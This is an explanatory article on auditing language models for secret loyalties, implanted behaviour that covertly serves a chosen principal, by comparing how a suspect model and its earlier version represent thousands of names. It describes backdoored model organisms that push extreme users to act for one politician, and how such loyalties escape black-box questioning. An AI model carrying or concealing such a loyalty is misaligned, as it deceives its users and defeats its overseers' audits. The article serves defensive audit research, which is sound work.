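# Finding a Hidden Loyalty by Comparing How Two Versions of a Language Model Represent Named Entities

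## Secret loyalties and why auditors compare two versions of a model

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Nobody can read these weights the way a programmer reads source code. If someone with access to the training has taught the model to favour a certain politician, company or government, no line of code will show it, and the model may answer almost every question as it otherwise would. An auditor who suspects a hidden loyalty does not know whom the model favours or in which situations.

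Sometimes the auditor has an earlier version of the same model, from before the suspected tampering, which she can use as a reference. She lists several thousand people, companies, states and other actors, puts each name into the same set of sentences, and runs the sentences through both models. Each model computes a long row of internal numbers at the name, and she subtracts one model's row from the other's. Later training will have changed the numbers for most names somewhat, so a change alone is little evidence of a hidden loyalty. She looks for a name whose change is out of line with all the others, and investigates that name further by other means. This procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts, but there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure on thousands of names.

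### What a secret loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the *principal*, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, for example. The definition also requires that someone caused the model to behave this way on purpose, as the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes explicit.

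Intent matters because models also acquire leanings by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, Grok had an undisclosed leaning towards Musk but not a secret loyalty, though the two could look much the same from the outside.

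Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they activate and by the range of actions they produce. A loyalty with narrow activation appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a password, while a model with a broadly activated loyalty checks every conversation for a chance to help the principal. The actions range from a single one fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal at that moment. A model that inserts one specific security flaw when it meets one specific password is narrow in both respects. An example that is broad in both respects comes from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which describes a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, with no password, and tries to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

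A narrow secret loyalty is close to what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two by what the attacker specifies. The attacker chooses the behaviour in an ordinary backdoor, but in a full secret loyalty chooses only the goal of advancing some principal X's interests, and the model has to work out how to serve it. The essay argues that the model must therefore represent, in some form, who X is and what X wants. This gives an auditor something to look for that someone searching for an ordinary backdoor doesn't have. The advantage is greater because the plausible principals are few enough to list, whereas a trigger could be almost any string of characters.

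### What questioning a loyal model finds

The obvious way to audit a model is to talk to it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well this works in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They used *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known hidden behaviour so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. They made theirs by *fine-tuning* existing models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They started with the versions of Qwen2.5 that have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Qwen2.5 is a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

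When a user shows extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician, the finished models encourage the user to act. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. Models of every size showed this loyalty in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the conditions were missing, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

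Lamerton and Roger then audited the model using five questioning techniques. They asked it directly about its loyalties. They wrote the opening words of its answer, or of a pretend private notepad, and let it continue. They also dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text about its own loyalty. Finally, they let it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they collected 30 responses per model at five levels of prior knowledge, and checked by hand every response an automated judge had flagged.

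| What the auditor already knows | Highest detection rate for any technique on any loyal model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the conditions that activate this one | 0% |
| The above, and the principal, but not the conditions | 17% |
| Both the principal and the conditions | 33% |

Zero hits in 30 responses is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, although pooling the five techniques for one model gives zero in 150 and lowers that limit to about 2%. The 17% is a best case, since it comes from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and most techniques at that level found nothing or nearly nothing. Still, telling the auditor whom the loyalty serves helped a little, while telling her when it activates did not help at all. Comparing thousands of names is meant to supply the principal's name.

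A more elaborate audit did little better. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over many turns. The loyalty never appeared on the first three levels. When the auditor knew both the principal and the conditions in full, it appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of 20 audits for the three model sizes. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no implanted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Without that baseline, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that a model with no loyalty had one, so even a purely behavioural audit needs a reference model.

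These failures may not generalise far, because the loyalty in these models is brittle. It appears in about 70% of conversations like those in the tests, and less often when Petri steers the conversation. Some of the audits may have failed because there was little behaviour to observe, and a more reliable loyalty might be easier to provoke.

Comparing the two models' outputs on everyday text would not have exposed the loyalty either, at least on average. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each point in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If the reference gives fragment $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the suspect gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence at that point is

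$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree perfectly. Averaged over ordinary chat, it stayed below 0.006 nats for the three main models (a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). For scale, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 45% of the time diverge by about 0.005 nats. Three further 7-billion variants diverged more, by 0.020 to 0.024 nats, which is still small. A behaviour confined to rare conversations hardly moves an average over common ones.

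Lamerton and Roger also trained an ablated version of the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out one ingredient of the training. It stayed neutral in only 81% of conversations about politicians other than the principal, a share they call the principal selectivity, compared with 99% to 100% for the main models. The ablated model extended its loyalty to one politician in 9 of 17 conversations and to another in none of 11, and the politicians who benefited most tended to resemble the principal politically. The samples per politician are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger suspect that their automated judge overcounted, so the true overall rate of spillover may be nearer 13% than 19%. Still, a carelessly installed loyalty can evidently attach to a type of politician, and an auditor should then expect a cluster of unusual names around the principal rather than a single name.

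An auditor could in theory find the principal by brute force, running a full behavioural audit for every combination of possible principal and activating condition. Lamerton and Roger judge this too expensive. With 5,000 names, ten candidate conditions and 20 automated audits per combination, it would take a million multi-turn conversations, each of which needs a judge. They suggest that methods with access to the model's internals may succeed where questioning failed, and encourage others to try such methods on their models.

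### What there is to see inside

Auditors call a method *black-box* if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and *white-box* if it also uses the model's weights or the numbers it computes while producing an output. Comparing how two versions of a model represent names is a white-box method because it uses these computed numbers.

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common surname may be one token and a rare one four. It looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a row of typically a few thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer computes two things and adds both to the vector:

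$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) works on the current token alone. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes its value at any layer as the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have written into it. Here, an *activation* is the value of this running total at one token and one layer. Attention in these models cannot use later tokens, so the activation at a name reflects only the name and the words before it.

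Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes its activations. Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, a technique that takes fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction, so that the model multiplies by $W + BA$ instead of a matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. LoRA normally leaves the table of embeddings unchanged. When it does, a politician's name enters both models as the same vector and any difference builds up in the layers, so an auditor who compared only the embedding tables would miss it.

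To interpret activations, researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier that usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They train it on labelled examples to distinguish, for instance, friendly sentences from hostile ones. They commonly measure its performance by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

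In *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software project, 2vane trained a probe to distinguish the activations of a secretly loyal model from those of a closely matched neutral one. 2vane reports an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mention the principal. This is encouraging, but the probe was trained on labelled examples from both models and did not work when transferred from one principal to another, so an auditor who does not know the principal cannot train such a probe.

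White-box access does not guarantee success either. Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, including some secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an automated investigator audit them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools overall were black-box ones that use a helper model to generate many varied prompts. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, helped mainly with the easier targets. Lamerton and Roger's zeros therefore do not settle which approach is better. However, AuditBench pools 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and a loyalty to one unknown name may be harder to find by chance through prompting than most of them.

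### Why a second model helps

An auditor with only one model has no obvious standard for what its activations should be. Every model represents a head of government differently from a bakery, and it may represent two heads of government differently for reasons unrelated to a hidden loyalty. An earlier version of the same model provides a separate standard for each name. If the earlier version already represented a politician as famous, controversial and widely quoted, subtracting its activations from the later version's removes what the two share and leaves the changes made by the later training.

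Researchers call the general approach of comparing two versions of a model *model diffing*. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents it as a way to speed up labour-intensive audits. In one auditing exercise, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a model, and some failed after tens of hours of work. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the difference in activations between a model and its fine-tuned successor often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even when both models process unrelated web pages. They warn that the trace is clear partly because researchers train their model organisms on a single theme, and that mixing other material into the training data mostly removes it.

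A drawback of subtraction is that it shows everything the later training changed, harmless or not. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a method that compares a fine-tuned model only with its base may be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. For each backdoored model, they therefore trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, and comparison with the controls showed that two of their apparent detections were false. A real auditor cannot train such a control because she does not have the training data. The long list of names is a partial substitute. Nearly all of the names are unconnected to the loyalty, so their changes indicate how the same training ordinarily affects a name.

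The auditor needs the weights of both models to compute their activations. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window or a paid interface cannot use the method unless the developer runs it for her. The base model is often available for download when a third party has adapted the suspect model from a public one. If a company trained the suspect model from scratch, the auditor depends on the company's *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. The best choice is usually the checkpoint from which the suspect model was trained, since a more distant one adds changes unrelated to the suspected loyalty.

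The reference must also be clean, because subtraction removes from the difference any loyalty the reference already contains. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning a base model that was originally benign. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has to assume the same about her reference checkpoint, and she may have little evidence for it beyond the checkpoint's date and the record of who had access.

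## What counts as a model's representation of a named entity

An auditor with both models' weights still has to decide which numbers to compare. She needs one rule that turns each name into a single vector, and she has to apply it to both models.

She starts by writing $n$ sentences with a gap for a name and choosing a layer $\ell$. For each *candidate entity*, meaning each actor on her list, she puts the name into the gap, runs the sentence through a model and records the activation after layer $\ell$ at the last token of the name. The average of the $n$ recordings is the *entity vector*:

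$$v_M(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h^{M}_{\ell}\big(s_i(e),\,k_i\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $s_i(e)$ is sentence $i$ with the name $e$ in the gap, and $k_i$ is the position of the name's last token in that sentence. For instance, she records the activation at the last token of "Merkel" in "The newspaper ran a story about Angela Merkel". That activation also contains information about the newspaper and the story, and averaging over many different sentences reduces this effect. She computes one averaged vector per name from each model.

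### Why the last token of the name

Tokenizers often split names in ways that have little to do with their meaning. One common tokenizer splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and the embedding of "t" contains nothing about a mathematician, so the model's layers have to combine the pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this process for ordinary words such as "unhappiness", which is split into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the earliest layers, attention copies information from the first two pieces into the last one. The MLPs then add a representation of the whole word, in something like a dictionary lookup. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives a similar two-stage account, but only for words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole and that the researchers split artificially. It remains open whether models assemble naturally split names in the same way.

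For names there is more direct evidence about where the information ends up. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a technique called *causal tracing*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly continues with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually destroys the answer. Finally, they ran the noisy prompt again while resetting one activation to its original value. The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability it wins back:

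$$\mathrm{IE}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noisy name, one activation restored})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noisy name}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the activation after layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the activation contains. They took the 50 tokens that scored highest for each activation and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It stayed well below that at the name's first token, the token after the name and the end of the prompt. Within the name, the last token has the advantage because only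 it can receive information from all the others. The averaged embeddings of the name's tokens gave only about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of this information comes from the layers rather than the embedding table.

Later work largely agrees that models recall facts at the last name token, but finds that the parts of the model involved vary. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP parts mattered most at that token, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention parts mattered more. An auditor who recorded only MLP outputs could therefore miss a change in a Qwen model, whereas the residual stream contains both contributions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026)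 also traces the recall of facts to the last token of the name, in models that fill in masked words and can read text in both directions.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) pose the most serious challenge to this convention in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They tried to regenerate full names from the activation at the last token. With only that activation, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With the original sentence as well, one of these models, Phi-2, improved from 64% to 93%. The last token's activation therefore often doesn't contain the whole name, because the model can copy the rest from earlier in the text.

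Compared with using the last token alone, averaging the activations over all tokens of the name made the name easier to regenerate but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France. An auditor cares about what the model associates with an actor, not how to spell the actor's name, so this evidence favors the last token. The evidence covers simple facts, though, and the result might differ for attitudes. A single run produces the activations at all the name's tokens, so the auditor can also compute the average and check whether it changes her results.

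### Which layer

The early layers seem to determine which entity a name refers to. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how cleanly a model's activations separate different entities that share a name, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the 32-layer Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8. Across the five models they tested, separation was best about a fifth of the way through the layers. By contrast, the associations that Geva and colleagues counted kept increasing into the upper layers.

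None of this shows which layer's activation for a name a loyalty would change most. It is sensible to record several layers, such as those a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and to choose them before looking at any results. An auditor who tries every layer and keeps the one where a name stands out most will nearly always find such a name, whether or not the model has a hidden loyalty.

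Subtracting the two models' vectors also assumes that both models represent a name in roughly the same way. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 well-known entities, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the single MLP neuron that responds most strongly and consistently to the name. In 99% of cases, it was in the first six layers. When they reversed the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at nearly 1. They found this kind of selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model had nearly the same neurons for the same names, even after fairly extensive fine-tuning. In other model families, the effects were weaker and less consistent.

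### What the activation at a name cannot contain

The sentences "Acme won the contract" and "The contract was won by Acme" report the same event, but a left-to-right model computes different activations at "Acme". In the first, the name comes before everything else, so the activation would be the same if the sentence were "Acme poisoned the river". In the second, the model has already processed the rest of the sentence, so the activation can reflect that a contract was won.

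For the entity vector this restriction is mostly an advantage, since the auditor wants to know what the model associates with an actor before the prompt supplies any information about that actor. But it also means that fifty sentences that differ only after the name all produce the same activation at the name, so the text before the name has to vary. To get a stable vector for a name, Meng and colleagues generated 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, put the name at the end of each and averaged the resulting activations. Many models also compute abnormally large values at the first token of a text, whatever it is, which is another reason not to begin with the name.

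An auditor who wants to know how the model processes something the actor did has to take the reading at a later token, such as "contract" in the first sentence, but not much later. *Slot Machines* (2026) used probes to test which entities' traits one can read from each token in a text that describes several entities in turn. Tokens carried information about the current entity and, more weakly, the previous one. Information about earlier entities faded quickly, except for the first one in the text. The auditor should therefore use a sentence that names only one actor and take the reading soon after the event.

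The model predicts its next word from its representation at the end of the prompt, so that representation is useful for studying what the model is about to do, such as which supplier it will recommend, but poor for identifying an actor. *NER Retriever* (2025), a system that searches text for entities of a given type, had a retrieval precision of 0.19 using the last token of the name and 0.03 using the end-of-text token.

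Sakata and colleagues avoided some of these trade-offs by giving the model each sentence twice in a row and reading the activation at the second mention of the name. With "Acme won the contract. Acme won the contract.", the activation at the second "Acme" can reflect the whole event. But people rarely write like this, and a model may treat the repetition as something to copy.

The restriction also matters for loyalties that are triggered only under narrow conditions. For example, neutral sentences do not meet the conditions that trigger the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, so the entity vectors may show little sign of it. If the auditor suspects a particular condition, she can write a second set of sentences that state it before the name, because text after the name cannot affect the activation there.

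### Names that do not match actors neatly

The principal is a person or an organisation, but a name is only a string that different entities can share. Shared surnames are the most common difficulty. "Jordan" could be an athlete, an economist or a country. With a full name, the model can use the first name to tell which is meant. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of how this works: attention copies "Michael" into the activation at "Jordan", and an MLP then combines the two and retrieves basketball. Full names are therefore safer entries, while an ambiguous single name needs words before it that show which entity is meant. Sakata and colleagues found that Llama-2 separates Georgia the country from Georgia the US state by layer 8, but only when the sentence is repeated, so that the model has the full context before the second mention.

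Different names for the same entity often share a representation, at least when the entity is famous. Yona and colleagues recovered the same neuron for most spellings of "Barack Obama", for variants of "FBI" and for the name of Paris in several languages. This agreement weakens when two names have little in common. The Spanish basketball club Saski Baskonia, for example, also appears in texts as Taugrés, and Llama-2's separation score for the club was only 0.5. The auditor should give every alias its own entry. If all of an actor's aliases change in a similar way, the training probably changed how the model represents the actor, whereas a change in one spelling alone may concern only the string.

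Names that end in the same word are harder to tell apart. In the list of neurons that Yona and colleagues published, "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" have the same neuron, and so do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". One neuron is a small part of an entity vector, but the overlap suggests that a change to one name's vector could also appear in the other's. This is a problem for companies named after their founders. "Michael Dell" ends in "Dell", so a loyalty to either the man or the company might appear in both vectors. Adding a legal suffix to the company's name does not solve this, because the last token is then a word like "Inc." that thousands of companies share.

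A person and an office are different principals even when the person holds the office. A model loyal to the French presidency would transfer its loyalty to a new president after an election, while a model loyal to the current president would not. The auditor can compare the two versions' representations of the office, its current holder and a few predecessors separately. If all of these representations have changed, the office is the more likely principal. However, a model may still associate the office with whoever held it when its training data ended.

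A model may have hardly any representation of an obscure actor to compare. Morand and colleagues found that a model's ability to regenerate a name depends more on how often the name occurs in training text than on how many tokens it has. For a rare name, the entity vector may mostly reflect the spelling and the surrounding sentence. If later training has taught the suspect model about that actor, the vector could change a great deal, which would help an auditor looking for an obscure principal. But training on harmless news articles about a newly elected mayor could change the mayor's vector in a similar way.

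Finally, a model could be loyal to someone it can identify only by description, such as "the engineer who wrote this training code" or "whoever holds this cryptographic key". An auditor can enter descriptions and read the activation at the last token of each. Models do resolve some phrases this way. Morand and colleagues generated "Paris" from the activation at the end of "City of Lights", but that phrase is a well-known nickname. A description the model cannot connect to a known actor will not lead to a name, and nobody can list every possible description.

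### Why the principals can be listed, and when they cannot

The method can only find a principal who is on its list of candidates. Compiling such a list is arguably feasible because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, and that actor needs access to the model's training or the resources to obtain it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI labs as candidates. This group is large but finite, unlike the possible triggers of an ordinary backdoor.

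According to the same essay, a shorter list does not automatically make the search less work. To test a guessed trigger, an auditor runs it once and looks at the output. To test a guessed principal by behaviour, she needs many tests in many contexts, and she has to tell systematic favouritism from noise. Comparing representations makes the first pass much less work. With 5,000 names and 50 sentences per name, each about 12 tokens long, each model processes about 3 million tokens and generates none. The auditor can then reserve the behavioural tests for the names that stand out.

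The argument has gaps. If the loyalty depends on a secret password, the suspect may represent its principal normally until the password appears, and a list of actors won't help the auditor guess it. The principal may also not be prominent. An executive at an AI company, or an engineer with access to the training, could make the model loyal to himself. Such people often have no encyclopaedia entry, so the auditor should use the developer's records to add to the list everyone who could have altered the training data or the weights. An attacker can also direct the loyalty to a front company or a charity. The comparison might then flag the front, and it would take an ordinary investigation to find out who is behind it.

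### Building the list and the sentences

The best precedent for a list of this size comes from a study of political bias. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. They started from Pantheon, a database of 88,937 notable people that its makers compiled from Wikipedia. They kept only people with a full name, removed anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, and required a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They then scored the rest for fame:

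$$\text{score}=\ln L+\ln v-\ln \mathrm{CV},$$

where $L$ is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, $v$ is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV (the coefficient of variation) measures how unevenly those views are spread over time. Steady interest therefore scores higher than a brief burst. The required score depended on occupation. Activists, political scientists and diplomats needed no minimum, politicians and soldiers needed 13, and people in fields such as business, law and journalism needed 15.

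An auditor looking for principals would change several of these choices. Dead politicians are implausible principals, although they remain useful for comparison. The threshold for including business executives should be lower than in this study. The requirement of six languages removes many deputy ministers, fund managers and regional governors, who may have motive and means. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their list contains too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans, so an auditor worried about a particular region should add names from that region by hand.

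Pantheon contains only people. For states, ministries, parties, companies, armed groups and religious bodies, the auditor can use Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. It also records aliases, founders and office holders. Entity lists from existing research are a poor substitute. For example, the 200 entities that Yona and colleagues took from a question set derived from Wikidata include 82 places but only 6 organisations.

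The list also needs names comparable to each plausible principal. Fame and name length affect activations in every model, and the auditor can correct for them later only if the list contains enough names of similar fame and length. For a finance minister, that means other finance ministers with about as much coverage and the same number of tokens, which the auditor has to count with the model's own tokenizer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) groups 100 names in this way for a Qwen3 model, where "Netanyahu" is one token and "Beyoncé" is two.

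The sentences should be neutral, place several words before the name, and make sense for a person, a company or a state. Suitable openings include "The article was mainly about" and "Later that day they discussed". If the suspect model is a chat model, some sentences should be in its chat format. Buyl and colleagues used "Tell me about" followed by the name, because it resembles an ordinary request and does not reveal that the researchers want an opinion.

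Yona and colleagues used openings such as "The origin of" and "The location of", with 100 different attributes. Some of these attributes, such as "main criticism" and "threat", would be unsuitable here because the activation at the name reflects the words before it. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's removes much of this effect, since both models receive the same words. But a loyal model might process criticism of its principal differently from the reference model. That would be worth testing in a separate set of sentences, so that it doesn't affect the neutral average.

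Before comparing the models, the auditor can check whether she has enough sentences. She splits them randomly in half and computes every entity vector, and the difference between the two models, separately for each half. If the halves give clearly different results for the same name, the results still depend on the sentences as much as on the entity, and she needs to write more sentences.

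## How far an entity's representation has moved

For each name on her list, the auditor now has one entity vector from the reference model and one from the suspect. Subtracting the first from the second gives the *entity shift*:

$$d(e)=v_S(e)-v_R(e),$$

where $S$ stands for the suspect and $R$ for the reference. Researchers call the individual numbers in such a vector its coordinates. To rank the names she has to reduce each shift to a single figure. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same names differently.

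### Length and direction

An invented example with three coordinates shows how the common measures work. Suppose the reference represents some company as $(3, 4, 0)$ and the suspect represents it as $(3.2, 4.1, 1.0)$. The shift is $(0.2, 0.1, 1.0)$, and its length is the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

$$\|d\|=\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2+1.0^2}\approx 1.02 .$$

Whether a length of 1.02 is large depends on the size of the vectors, and activations often grow from layer to layer. The *relative length* $\|d\|/\|v_R\|$ adjusts for this. The reference vector here has length 5, so the relative length is about 0.20. If a name has an unusually short reference vector, even a small change can have a large relative length.

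The *cosine distance* ignores length and compares only directions:

$$1-\frac{v_R\cdot v_S}{\|v_R\|\,\|v_S\|}\approx 0.018 .$$

The cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the suspect's vector were $(6, 8, 0)$, twice the reference's, the cosine distance would be 0 even though the shift had length 5.

Experiments on other questions show that the choice between straight-line and cosine distance can matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) relates distances between activations to a score for how "evil" fine-tuned models behave. For one of Google's Gemma 3 models, fine-tuned on insecure code, the two distances correlated with the score in opposite directions. The straight-line distance mostly reflected the size of the activations, with a correlation of 0.99. But size is sometimes useful information. *Spatiotemporal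 Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of activations to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and for reasoning models the cosine versions did much worse than straight-line distance, often worse than chance. Neither result concerns names, so it seems safest to compute both measures and look closely at any name they rank very differently.

A length cannot be negative, so noise from the choice of sentences makes every shift look somewhat longer than it is. The auditor can correct for this by measuring the shift separately on two random halves of her sentences and taking the dot product of the two results. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average the dot product equals the squared length of the true shift.

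### A few coordinates can dominate the result

These formulas weight every coordinate equally, but some coordinates are far larger than others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B. At most four of roughly 40,000 values were far larger than the rest, with the largest about 2,600 and the median 0.2. These values always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in every model examined so far, although the size of the values varies widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

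This problem doesn't usually affect a name in the middle of a sentence. It may affect a company name that ends in "Inc.", because some tokenizers make the full stop a separate token, which is then the last token of the name.

Subtraction removes most of a huge value if it is nearly the same in both models, but even a small remainder can distort the measured shift. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 across texts. If later training changed this value by 1%, the shift in that coordinate would change by about 26, more than a hundred times the size of a typical coordinate. Rounding can also matter, because neighbouring values near 2,557 are 16 apart in bfloat16, a number format many people use to run these models. The auditor should therefore run both models at higher precision if she can.

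Raw distances can be misleading for ordinary tokens too. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2 and three other models of its generation, whose activations have 768 coordinates. In the later layers, one to five "rogue" coordinates dominated both cosine similarity and straight-line distance. When they left out three coordinates in GPT-2's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and found that the coordinates that dominated the similarities were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. An auditor who uses raw distances could therefore rank thousands of names by a few numbers that have little to do with the model's behaviour.

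Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the similarities agree better with human judgments of which words are alike. The auditor can calculate the averages and standard deviations from the reference model's entity vectors and use them for both models. This divides each coordinate of the shift by how much that coordinate normally varies between names. A coordinate that hardly varies then gets a very large weight, so she should set a minimum for the divisor.

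### When the two models share coordinates

Subtraction requires each coordinate to play the same role in both models. This is normally a reasonable assumption for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning usually changes the reference's weights only a little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a small Gemma 3 model on different tasks, including logical inference and refusing harmful requests, and compared activations before and after at three layers. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96.

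That number is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the rogue coordinates give almost any two words a cosine similarity near 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. Chopra also passed the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the late layer, the similarity of the resulting feature lists fell as low as 0.56. So two activations can point in nearly the same direction and still differ considerably in what they encode.

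The auditor can test the assumption more directly on her own list. After standardising, she checks whether the suspect's vector for each name is closer to the reference's vector for that name than to the reference's vector for any other name. If this holds for nearly all names, she can subtract one model's vectors from the other's. If it fails for most of them, the suspect may not descend from the reference, or the later training may have been too extensive for a simple comparison.

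Models trained separately from different random starting weights can represent the same things along different axes, so the auditor would first have to fit a map from one to the other. A common choice is *orthogonal Procrustes*, which finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings paired vectors as close together as possible. If row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the reference's vector for name $i$, and row $i$ of $B$ holds the suspect's, the problem is

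$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|AQ-B\|_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm adds up all the squared differences. The solution has a simple form, which *Rotate2Think* (2026) presents together with the usual first step of subtracting the average vector from each model. One factors the matrix $A^\top B$ by singular value decomposition into $U\Sigma V^\top$, and the best map is $Q=UV^\top$.

Such a map can work well even between models trained on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted one between an English-only model and a German-only model, using translated sentences as pairs. When they rotated an activation from the English model and inserted it into the German model, the German model's answer about a country's capital usually changed to the English model's. More flexible maps reduced the fitting error but made it harder to match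 sentences with their translations. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Procrustes needs vectors with the same number of dimensions, a linear relation between the models, and known pairs. The auditor has the pairs, since both models have processed the same names, but the vectors of two unrelated models may differ in dimension.

The greater danger for an audit is that aligning the two models can hide a real change or make unchanged names appear to have moved. For example, suppose the reference represents two names as perpendicular arrows of equal length. In the suspect, the first arrow is unchanged and the second has turned 30 degrees away from it. The best-fitting rotation is 15 degrees, which splits the error evenly, so both names appear to have moved by 15 degrees. One name among thousands has far less influence on the fit, but a rotation in 4,000 dimensions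 has about 8 million adjustable numbers, so it can still absorb real differences.

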